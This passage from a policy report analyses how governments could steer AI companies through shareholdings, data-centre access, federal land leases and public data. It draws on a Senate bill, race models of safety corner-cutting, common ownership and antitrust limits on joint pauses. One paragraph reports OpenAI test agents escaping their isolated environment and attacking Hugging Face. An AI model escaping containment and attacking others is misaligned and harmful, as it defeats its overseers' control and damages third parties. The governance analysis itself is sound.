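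A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation. One seat would go to a representative of labour, and others to people with experience of AI, privacy or public safety. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and couldn't use them to coordinate competing companies.

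The commission would place as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. They would have to promote five goals, which don't include profit: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would override directors' ordinary duties, so a representative could vote to delay a release even if the delay cost shareholders money, and nobody could sue on the grounds that the vote served those goals. This may be the bill's most important provision for steering AI, since votes would achieve much less if the law still required the government's directors to put shareholders first.

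The bill doesn't rank the five goals, so if one representative wanted to pause a training run for safety reasons, another might argue that the pause would lead to job losses. The bill is also loosely drafted in places. One clause bars anyone on an AI company's board from being a commissioner, while another requires reports on the actions of commissioners who sit on those boards.

### Counting the votes

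For example, a company might have 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each. The founders would control it with 100 of the 190 votes. Under the bill, the company would issue 90 new ordinary shares and 10 new founders' shares to the fund.

| Holder | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 100 (53%) | 100 (26%) |
| Ordinary shareholders | 90 (47%) | 90 (24%) |
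| Public fund | 0 | 190 (50%) |
| Total | 190 | 380 |

The founders lose control. If everybody votes, the fund can block any proposal but needs at least one vote from somebody else to pass one. The rule that the fund receives some of every class of share makes a large difference. If the company had given the fund 100 ordinary shares instead, the fund would have owned half of the company but held only 100 of 290 votes, about 34%.

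Delaware's default rules require a majority of all outstanding votes for a merger or a charter amendment, so the fund, with half the votes, could block these but couldn't pass them alone. On most other questions, only the votes at the meeting count, and in practice many small shareholders don't vote. If holders of 10 ordinary shares stayed away, the fund would have 190 of 370 votes and would win. Directors normally need only more votes than their rivals, so unless the company's charter provided otherwise, the fund could then elect the whole board, which would give it nearly full control over who runs the company.

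The fund's voting power could also grow. Founders' shares commonly turn into ordinary shares when the founders sell them. If that happened here and the fund's shares kept their ten votes each, the fund would hold 190 of 290 votes, nearly two thirds.

### Control that doesn't come from ordinary shares

This arithmetic works for companies whose shareholders choose the board, but at Anthropic the trust elects most of the directors through its single Class T share. The bill covers all stock, so Anthropic would presumably have to issue a second Class T share to the fund. The trust and the fund would then have one vote each and would have to agree to elect a Class T director. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until shareholders elect successors, so if the two deadlocked, the directors the trust had already chosen would stay, at least until a court stepped in.

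The founders' Class F stock is easier to divide, because its votes total 50.1% however many shares there are. If there were two such shares, the founders' company and the fund would each have about 25%. The fund would also get half of the Class A votes, bringing it to 50% of the general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under the bill, they probably couldn't do so without the fund's agreement.

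OpenAI would be harder to divide because some of the control over it doesn't come from stock. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. If the foundation's right to appoint directors belongs to a class of stock, the fund would get half of that class, but it couldn't get a share of the committee's power through stock. To stop a release, the fund would have to elect directors who could do so themselves, and the foundation's committee would keep a separate veto.

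A company that expected S. 4825 to pass could try to move more of its control into contracts or outside bodies. The bill would override charters that blocked issuing shares, but it has no general rule against these arrangements. A later version would need one, or founders might keep control of a company while the government owned half its shares.

A government could also gain control more cheaply through a share like the one held by Anthropic's trust, which has more say over who sits on the company's board than any other shareholder but no claim on its profits. The government could ask for such a share in return for contracts or electricity supplies, without taking half of the company. However, this arrangement would lack the trust's independence from politicians.

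### Voting compared with selling

An investor who dislikes what a company does can sell the shares or vote with them. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two using a model in which some investors care about harm to other people. In the model, if most shareholders care even slightly, voting produces the best outcome for society, while selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling does more good than voting, but neither generally leads to the best outcome.

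The lab in the earlier example could save $20 million by skipping safety tests, at a cost of $50 million to outsiders. A saver who owns a millionth of the lab would lose $20 if the tests went ahead, while everyone else together would gain about $30 million. She votes for the tests as long as she values a stranger's dollar at a millionth of her own or more. A founder who owns half of the lab would lose $10 million, and would have to value a stranger's dollar at a quarter of his own or more to vote the same way. Founder control therefore makes voting much less effective, because it gives the votes to the people who would lose the most money from caution.

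If the saver sells her shares instead, somebody else buys them, and the price falls only enough that the buyers are willing to hold more of the company. A manager who cares about the share price will still skip the tests if the fall costs shareholders less than the $20 million the company saves.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund mostly uses its shares to vote on company proposals. In 2023, it published guidance asking boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI. In February 2024, it supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, that Apple report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple's board opposed the proposal, which failed with 37.5% of the votes. That is high support for a proposal a board opposes, but the result would not have bound Apple even if the proposal had passed. The proposal also covered only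 reporting, not Apple's decisions about AI.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes, so any proposal he opposes fails even if every other shareholder supports it. The model in *Exit versus Voice* assumes that shareholders can vote directly on whether a company does something harmful. At most AI companies, they can vote only on who sits on the board, and in some cases they can't do that either.

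### Income without management

The British economist James Meade wanted the state to own a large part of the economy without running it. In *Agathotopia* (1989), he described an imaginary country where the state owned about half of the nation's productive wealth and used the income to pay every citizen a social dividend, while private managers ran the companies. He called this topsy-turvy nationalisation because it reversed what Britain had done after the Second World War. The British state had taken over the management of industries but paid compensation to the old owners, so much of the income still went to them.

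Meade's plan and Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would give the state about the same share of ownership but differ on what it should do with that share. Meade's approach avoids managers investing less because they expect officials to overrule them, but it would do nothing to delay an AI release or pause a training run. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund and Anthropic's own fund are much closer to Meade's plan than to Sanders's.

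A government that buys shares but never votes them gives more power to whoever controls the remaining votes. If it bought 45 of the 90 ordinary shares in the example above and didn't vote them, the founders would hold 100 of the 145 votes cast, or 69%, up from 53%.

### What each kind of stake could change

The table applies the six decisions to three kinds of stake. The last column assumes that the fund's votes elect most of the board.

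| Decision | Passive stake, as at Intel | Golden share | Half of the votes, as under S. 4825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | No | Yes, if releases are on the list | Yes, through the board |
| Pause a training run | No | Only if listed, and if the company reports the run | Yes, if directors hear of the problem in time |
| Protect a model's weights | No | Can block a transfer but can't improve security | Can change budgets and managers |
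| Limit internal AI research | No | Difficult to define in advance | Yes, if the directors can see it happening |
| Choose which work to replace | No | Hardly | In part, since customers also decide |
| Reach foreign and open-weight models | No | Can stop the company publishing its own weights | Same as a golden share |

Lack of information is the main obstacle in the last column. A director can ask for test results and question staff, but most boards meet only a few times a year, and a training run can go wrong in an afternoon. The Observer article argues that no office in Washington could monitor every customer, shipment and partnership across the government's investments, so companies need officers inside them to do it. Nvidia's board said the company's new compliance chief would report to the board, but within a week it placed the post under the chief executive. A public owner with half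 the votes could insist that the compliance chief report to the board.

Voting is also slow. The fund would elect its first directors at a shareholders' meeting, which might be months away. Some companies slow this further by having shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year. Anthropic will switch to that system once the founders' special share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and a new majority owner would then need two annual elections to win a majority of the seats that shareholders elect.

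## Could one public shareholder slow a race between AI companies?

A government that asks an AI company to delay a model can expect the company to object that a rival will release one first. If the government held shares in both companies, it could ask both to wait, and it would lose less if one overtook the other. Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds shares in several competing companies.

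### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

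In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals this expected loss of *ε*/*n*, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

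With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the race ends in disaster half the time. If *e* falls to 0.8, the risk falls to 37.5%, and at *e* = 0.5 both teams take full precautions. With five teams, the risk at *e* = 0.5 is still 60%. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because the model has a single race with a single prize, whereas real AI companies release new models every few months and several can profit at once.

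Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Shared ownership could lower it too, since a team's owners would keep part of the prize if the other team won. But a shared owner would also learn which company was ahead, and in the model the risk is higher when both teams know each other's capabilities. At *e* = 0.5 it is 42% instead of zero, because a leader with a close rival still cuts corners. A fund with directors on both boards would therefore have to keep each company's progress secret from the other.

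### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to finish their safety tests or rush. The table shows one company's expected profit in billions of dollars, with the rival's in brackets, after allowing for accidents that would hurt both.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 (50) | 16 (64) |
| Company rushes | 64 (16) | 32 (32) |

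A manager who counts only her own company's profit will rush whether or not the rival does. Rushing earns her company 64 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 32 instead of 16 if the rival rushes. Both companies therefore rush and earn 32 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had been careful.

If each manager also counts a fraction *w* of the rival's profit, a team in the race model that would otherwise care only about its own success has *e* = 1 − *w*.

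- If the rival is careful, care is worth 50 + 50*w* and rushing is worth 64 + 16*w*. Care is better once *w* passes 14/34, or about 0.41.
- If the rival rushes, care is worth 16 + 64*w* and rushing is worth 32 + 32*w*. Care is better once *w* passes 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 the two are equal.

Being careful is therefore a manager's better choice, whatever her rival does, only when *w* reaches 0.5. Between 0.41 and 0.5, each manager will be careful if she trusts the other to be, so an inspector whom both believed might be enough to make them both careful.

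A smaller *w* would make an agreement to slow down easier to keep, though it wouldn't stop the race. A manager with no interest in the rival gains 14 by breaking such an agreement. With *w* at 0.21 she gains only about 7, so a penalty half as large would deter her.

### From shareholdings to *w*

Economists usually calculate *w* with a formula from Salop and O'Brien's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). Each owner wants the highest total value for all the shares they hold. The manager tries to please every owner, and gives each one influence in proportion to their stake in her company. If owner *i* holds a fraction *aᵢ* of her company and *bᵢ* of the rival, then adding up what the owners want gives

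*w* = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / Σ*aᵢ*²

The table applies this to three cases in which a public fund is the only investor in both companies.

| Owners of each company | Calculation | *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 5%, one other owner 95% | 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²) | 0.003 |
| Fund 5%, 95 other owners 1% each | 0.05² / (0.05² + 95 × 0.01²) | 0.21 |
| Fund 50%, one other owner 50% | 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) | 0.5 |

A 5% stake, the size Altman reportedly offered Washington, would have almost no effect at a company with one dominant owner. Under S. 4825, *w* would be at least 0.5, because nobody could have more influence than a fund with half of every class of share. If the other owners each held 1%, *w* would be 0.98, and the companies would behave almost as if they had merged. The bill's 50% matches the threshold in the example only by coincidence, and different profits would change the threshold.

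A government with a much larger stake in one AI lab than in another might slow the second mainly to help the first. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), which applies the formula to lithium mining and refining, notes that the weight one company places on another's profit can exceed 1 and can differ from the weight in the other direction. Suppose a government owned 5% of one lab and 50% of another, with 1% holders owning the rest of each. The first lab's manager would value a dollar of the second lab's profit at about $2.10, while the second lab's manager would value a dollar of the first lab's profit at about 10 cents.

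S. 4825 would also give the fund a half share in the companies that make AI chips, which earn more when labs race. With *w* at 0.5 and the fund owning half of the chipmaker, a manager would count half of the chipmaker's profit too. If one lab's rushing raised the chipmaker's profit by more than $6 billion, each lab would again rush regardless of what the other did.

The formula includes only profits, but a public owner may also care about harm to its citizens. A fund that owns 5% of a rival gets 5 cents of each dollar the rival earns, but it could count each dollar of harm to the public in full. A manager weighing the fund's interests would then give a dollar of public harm twenty times as much weight as a dollar of the rival's profit.

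All of this depends on managers giving owners influence in proportion to their shares. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020) say in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* that research on corporate governance offers little guidance on whether managers do this. By the formula, the average *w* between S&P 500 companies rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. In *Common Ownership in America*, they point out that, taken literally, this would mean that over 10% of those companies were sacrificing their own profits to benefit others their investors owned, which they find unrealistic. The true *w* is probably lower than the formula gives, so even half of the shares might not be enough.

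### Evidence from airline tickets

The best-known evidence that common owners soften competition comes from American airlines, many of which have the same large asset managers among their main shareholders. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) tracked ticket prices on individual routes over time and estimated that tickets on the average route cost about 3–7% more than they would have under separate ownership. Passenger numbers tended to fall on routes where common ownership rose, so the higher prices can't be explained just by investors buying into airlines whose routes were becoming popular.

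"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" estimated that BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another asset manager, Barclays Global Investors, raised average airfares by about half a percent. Airline shares were a small part of both firms' holdings, so expected ticket prices are unlikely to have motivated the deal.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed the result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The first study's measure of common ownership combines shareholdings with each airline's market share, and they argued that only the market shares were linked to prices. When they held market shares fixed, the effect disappeared.

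Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (2022) that this test fails whenever an airline leaves a route. If two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves, the test still counts the remaining airline's share as half, although it now has the whole route. After correcting for this, they found a stronger link between ownership and prices than in their original study. The correction seems right, but they have never claimed that the route comparisons alone prove cause and effect.

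The common owner's other holdings may also matter. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* links higher fares to investors who own several airlines, but lower fares to investors who own companies across many industries. Fares were also lower where the three biggest index-fund managers held more. An owner of the whole economy loses when one industry overcharges the others. Norway's fund is that kind of owner. The fund in S. 4825 would own only AI and robotics companies, so it would have more reason to restrain competition.

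None of these studies measured safety. Companies that compete less may spend longer on testing, but they may also do less research, including safety research. When the European Commission reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, it argued that large common shareholders were likely to weaken competition to innovate.

### The ban on coordination

S. 4825, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a public fund strong enough as a shareholder to slow a race between AI companies, but it would forbid the most direct way of doing so. The commission that votes the fund's shares couldn't use its votes in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. Since the ban covers effects as well as intentions, a safety motive would be no defence. If the fund's directors at two labs both voted to postpone a release in the same month,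 a third lab could argue that they had broken the law.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, because directors with the same goals would tend to vote alike. It also cites Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The commission could appoint different people to each board, but they would all answer to it. However, fair competition is one of the five goals those directors would have to promote, which gives them a reason to oppose a joint delay.

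Under the ban, a director could still argue for a delay because of that lab's own test results. Managers might also compete less fiercely without being told to. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu think this may happen at airlines, because managers can choose an easier life if no large shareholder pushes them to compete. That might take some pressure off safety teams, but it wouldn't get two labs to pause training runs at the same time.

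The fund could arrange a joint pause only if Congress wrote an exception, perhaps for pauses after a failed safety test. The companies might also need legal protection. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, can forbid. It isn't clear whether a shared owner voting the same way at each company would count as an agreement between the companies.

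### The industry's calls to slow down

In 2026, AI companies without a common owner faced the same legal problem. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI researchers were among the signers of the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of them, Leo Gao, wrote that labs had to coordinate to survive.

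On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Altman and Musk backed him the same day. As a first step, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company. He thought the most effective way to set the pace was to regulate every US frontier company, since regulation would reach "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him.

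By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the request a ruse. The American Conservative article argued that the resulting rules would protect big companies from new competitors.

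Antitrust officials were sceptical as well. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety work was already legal. The 2014 official guidance that might serve as a model covers the exchange of technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on when to release a product.

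A leading AI company, quoted in Lawfare, has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the two-company example, that promise is hard to keep because a company gains 14 by rushing while its rival waits. A public owner of both companies could reduce that incentive and check from inside that each was keeping its word. But unlike an independent evaluator, the owner would also have a financial motive for both companies to be careful. Their combined profits would rise from 64 to 100, and a fund that owned half of each would collect half of the increase, including any part that came from higher prices.

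### Rivals abroad

If the two American labs were one player in the example and a Chinese company in which the fund held no shares were the other, *w* would be zero again, and the payoff from rushing would be 64, compared with 50 for not rushing. Congress has no practical way to make a Chinese company issue shares to the US Treasury. S. 4825 would treat some American companies that moved abroad as domestic, for instance if their former shareholders still owned more than half of the new company, but it would exempt those with substantial business in the new country.

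A government might also mind losing to a foreign country more than a private owner would. Armstrong and his co-authors mention, but don't model, enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A government that came even close to feeling this way about a foreign lab would have a reason to use its votes to speed up both companies in which it holds shares.

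## What can a government demand from those who use its data centres, data and land?

A government can require anyone who uses its data centres, data or land to accept its terms, including duties that no law imposes on the rest of the industry. As the owner of a data centre, it can stop a computation by closing the customer's account, whereas a shareholder who wants to change what happens inside an AI company has to persuade or replace its directors. But developers who find the terms too demanding will look for another supplier, so the government can't ask for much more than other suppliers do unless it offers something they lack.

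### What a data centre's operator can see and stop

Many AI developers rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. They propose four roles for compute providers and assess how well providers could have performed each with 2024 technology.

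| Role | What the provider does | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards the building, network and machines against theft and sabotage | Yes against opportunists, no against skilled attackers with plenty of money |
| Record keeper | Keeps track of who used how much computing power | Yes, and providers already did it for billing |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their work matches what they declared | Probably for identity, type of work and amount of compute; no for training data or safety tests |
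| Enforcer | Slows, limits or ends access | Yes for a whole account, no for one particular model |

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done, and check some of the customer's claims about it, without reading the customer's files. If a customer keeps 20,000 chips busy for 58 days, and each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total is about 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US order required developers to report a training run. If the customer claims to have trained ten small models instead, the provider can check whether the chips were working on one job or ten.

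The provider can't see what a model learned from, or whether anyone tested it, unless the customer shows it the code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Their assessment of what providers can detect mainly covers pre-training, the long first stage of training, and large-scale use by customers. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. That probably looks more like ordinary use from outside, so it may be harder to detect.

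The bigger problem is that some of the most important customers are also providers. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, but Google would then be checking itself.

### What a public operator adds

A private provider that cuts off a large AI developer loses one of its best customers. A public operator that doesn't depend on the developer's money can refuse service more easily. Like any owner, it can do so even if the developer hasn't broken the law.

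A government can also demand more information from those who use its data centres. Heim and colleagues thought it infeasible for a provider to check the details of a training run or stop one particular model. The obstacle was that the provider couldn't see the customer's code and data. A public operator can require customers to show both. Amazon could too, but its customers would move to a provider that didn't ask. A public operator's main advantage over a private one is probably that it can offer computing time free or below cost and ask for something in return.

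The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations, and found that they tended to share certain rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies those rules to AI, including shared computing power. The rules make clear who may use the resource, and members take in proportion to what they contribute. Most of the people affected can help change the rules. Those who check for violations answer to the users, and penalties start small.

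The last rule matters a great deal for a data centre. An operator whose only penalty is expulsion would rarely use it, because expelling a user over a late report could destroy months of work. Heim and colleagues list milder steps, such as slowing a job, reducing the number of chips, stopping a single job or imposing a fine. *Public AI* proposes "conditional computing", which means attaching public-interest terms to the use of public compute. It also proposes that those who benefit follow the same principles of openness in their own work, so that they don't turn a public resource into a private one.

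American law limits how far such terms can reach. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required health charities to adopt a government policy as their own to receive federal money, because the rule governed what they said outside the funded programme. Courts haven't settled how far training or publishing a model counts as speech, but a condition covering only work done on the public machine would be much safer legally than one that extended to everything else the lab did.

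### The conditions on federal land

The most detailed set of terms that any US government has written for AI developers came from its role as a landlord. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build data centres for frontier models. The companies would own the data centres and pay all the costs, including a market rent. In exchange, the two departments were to write certain terms into the leases or contracts, as far as the law and national security allowed. The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) sets them out:

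- Security: tenants must follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including for any model weights developed, used or stored at the site.
- Testing: companies that own or operate the data centres must sign an agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute on evaluating the models developed or run there for national-security and other significant risks.
- Investors: tenants must report who financed the site and the models running on it, and limit the role of anyone the Defense or Energy secretary considers a security risk.
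- Government use: the government gets access to the models for national security, on terms no worse than market rates.
- Small firms: tenants must plan to offer start-ups any computing power not dedicated to frontier training, on equal terms.
- Power and chips: tenants must buy enough new clean electricity to match the data centre's use hour by hour. Developers that own and run their own sites must also buy a share of their advanced chips from US factories or have a plan to make that possible.

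Applicants also had to describe their planned frontier training and proposed security measures. Officials would choose among applicants using several criteria, including each applicant's plans for dealing with "labor-related risks" from AI.

The security term was the strongest of these because it was tied to standards that the Commerce Department would choose and keep improving, so the duty could have become stricter over the years without a new lease. The testing term was weaker than it looks. Government evaluators would have tested the models, but the term didn't let anyone block a release, so a company could still have sold a model that did badly. A lease could have made passing the tests a condition of staying on the site, but the order didn't require that.

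No tenant of the Energy Department ever had to meet these terms. On 23 July 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order and issued his own, which offered developers loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces (Federal Register, 2025). The next day, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025).

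If companies had signed leases during the six months that Biden's order was in force, the terms would have stayed in the contracts after it ended, but the government, as landlord, could still have chosen not to enforce them.

### What the leases ask for now

The Energy Department has since offered its land widely. The table shows the projects with a named developer.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Position when announced |
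|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of the Japanese company SoftBank | 10 GW | Partnership announced in March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield for the data centres, NextEra Energy for the power | 1.8 GW | Developers chosen by July 2026, final documents still to be agreed |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |

The published terms are mostly about electricity. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) reports that SB Energy has promised 10 GW of new generation at Portsmouth. At Paducah, the new power plants and batteries must supply more than the campus needs, so that the surplus can go to the regional grid. The state's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand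 Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and mentions no terms about the AI models. At Savannah River, Amentum proposes to generate about 2 GW on the site, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons.

Under the terms for the Idaho site, developers get one or two years to build and at least ten to operate, with renewal after a formal review, and must restore the land at the end, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The Army, which is offering land at nine bases, wants power restored within an hour of a grid failure and then maintained without interruption for 14 days, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers*.

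The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for a lease at Oak Ridge, shows how the department's priorities have changed. It lists nine objectives for the lease, including secure computing capacity, environmental protection and low risk to the government, but none is about testing models. It does ask for proposals that could meet the computing needs of Oak Ridge National Laboratory from as early as October 2028. It also prohibits certain "entities of concern" and asks applicants about foreign connections, which resembles Biden's term on investors.

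Even a government that wanted to bring back the January 2025 terms would have difficulty applying them to the AI developer at Paducah. NextEra Energy (2026) describes Brookfield as the company that will lease the land and operate the campus. Brookfield is an investment firm that doesn't develop frontier models, so the AI developer will be its customer and may have no contract with the government. The lease would have to oblige Brookfield to include the government's terms in its customer contracts. Fixed lists of duties will also become outdated over a lease of ten years or more. Terms that refer to standards someone else keeps up to date, as Biden's security term did, would last better.

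A government's bargaining power also depends on how much better its site is than the company's best alternative. Suppose a company expects to earn $6 billion a year from a data centre, and a federal site would let it open a year sooner than private land would. The company would accept conditions that cost it up to about $6 billion in total. If the federal site saved it only a month, the limit would be about $500 million.

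Owning the land may give the government little leverage at many federal sites. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared 31 candidate sites and found that nearly every federal one lacked enough existing power for a one-gigawatt data centre. At that size, the energy equipment costs about as much as the data centre. A company that must build its own power plant can do so on private land too. Electricity could give the government more leverage than land, and in some places a federal corporation already supplies it, as the Tennessee Valley Authority does at Oak Ridge. RAND also recommends formal guidelines on who is responsible for security at these sites and who restores them afterwards.

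### Public computers

Governments that own the machines as well as the land under them could impose the stricter terms that a compute provider can enforce. Most government compute programmes are still small, and some have no large machine of their own.

| Programme | Size | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | A pilot since January 2024, running mostly on donated resources | US researchers and educators whose proposals are accepted |
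| Genesis Mission (US Energy Department) | The national laboratories' supercomputers; a 100,000-chip machine called Solstice announced in October 2025 | Laboratory scientists and approved outside partners |
| EuroHPC (European Union and partner countries) | 19 "AI factories" chosen by October 2025; its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips | European researchers and companies, with free time for small firms' research |
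| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 AI chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge | UK researchers and companies that apply |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet; a plan is due by 1 January 2027 | Not decided |

According to Sitaraman and Parek, Amazon's cloud business has provided computing power for the American research resource, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given access to models and tools. The government can choose which researchers benefit, but the donors can withdraw. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version. Sitaraman and Parek also warn that outsourcing leaves officials with a weaker understanding of the technology, which makes them worse at writing contracts. A public body needs that skill if its conditions are to have any effect.

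The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, gives the government more control. The order directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific datasets on one platform, with rules on who owns discoveries, which outsiders may take part and how they protect the data. The government sets these terms as the owner, and they suit the goal of speeding up science, but they don't require outside partners to change how they develop or release their own models.

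Europe's next step is "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, and private partners are expected to pay most of the cost. These would bring public compute closer to the frontier, but the private co-owners would want a return, and they would lose money from any access condition that put off paying customers.

Researchers and companies will accept strict conditions in return for computing time only if they believe the machine will be built. UK government support has wavered. In August 2024, a new government shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh that its predecessor had promised, then reversed the decision in June 2025 and offered up to £750 million. California's CalCompute is at an even earlier stage. A 2025 law created a group to plan this public computing cluster for safe, ethical and equitable AI, but funding the cluster would need a separate decision.

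It is hard to find a published case in which a condition on public compute made a developer change an AI project. This may be partly because people whose plans don't fit the conditions never apply. France gave BigScience, a research collaboration, time on a public supercomputer to train an open language model, and BigScience released the model as promised. But the researchers had started the project in order to build an open model, so the public computer made the model possible without changing its character. The clearest effects have been on where data centres are built. China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme puts them in the thinly populated west of the country, far from most of the people who use them, to spread the economic benefits.

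### Public data on conditions

Conditions on data have interrupted at least one AI project. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight to predict what might happen to a patient next, using records of about 57 million people in England with names removed. They worked in a secure computing environment run by NHS England, which manages the country's health service, and could use the data only for Covid-19 research. In June 2025, NHS England paused the work after doctors' representatives complained that nobody had consulted them about using family doctors' records to train AI.

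The rules were enforceable for two reasons. The data never left the public body's computers, so NHS England could stop the project by withdrawing access. People with an interest in the records were also watching, which is close to Ostrom's idea that monitors should answer to a resource's users. However, the complaint came after the model had been trained, so even a strict condition may be enforced late if nobody checks until someone objects.

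NHS England would have lost that power if it had sent out copies of the records, and it would lose its influence over the model if the weights left its computers. An owner that wants lasting influence therefore has to keep the records and the weights in its own environment, or insist on approving any copy that leaves. Federated learning, which Garrido-Merchán describes as a way to train a shared model without pooling the raw data, sends the model to each place that holds data and collects only what it learned there. This does more to protect the records than to give their owner control over the model.

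The UK government also plans a National Data Library to bring public datasets together. The government's influence will depend on whether companies get copies of the data or have to work inside the library, and on how easily the data can be replaced. A country's complete health records have few substitutes, but a language model can learn English from billions of other pages. *Public AI* suggests concentrating on datasets that fill gaps, for example in the many languages with little training data. A developer that wants to sell a medical system would accept conditions for access to health records, but those conditions would hardly affect one that wants to pause or speed up a general model.

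### What these assets could change

The table applies the six decisions to land leased on Biden's terms, a public data centre whose operator can inspect the work, and public data that never leaves the owner's computers.

| Decision | Land lease | Public data centre | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | No, although evaluators would see the model | Only if the terms forbid moving the weights out | Yes, for a model kept in the same environment |
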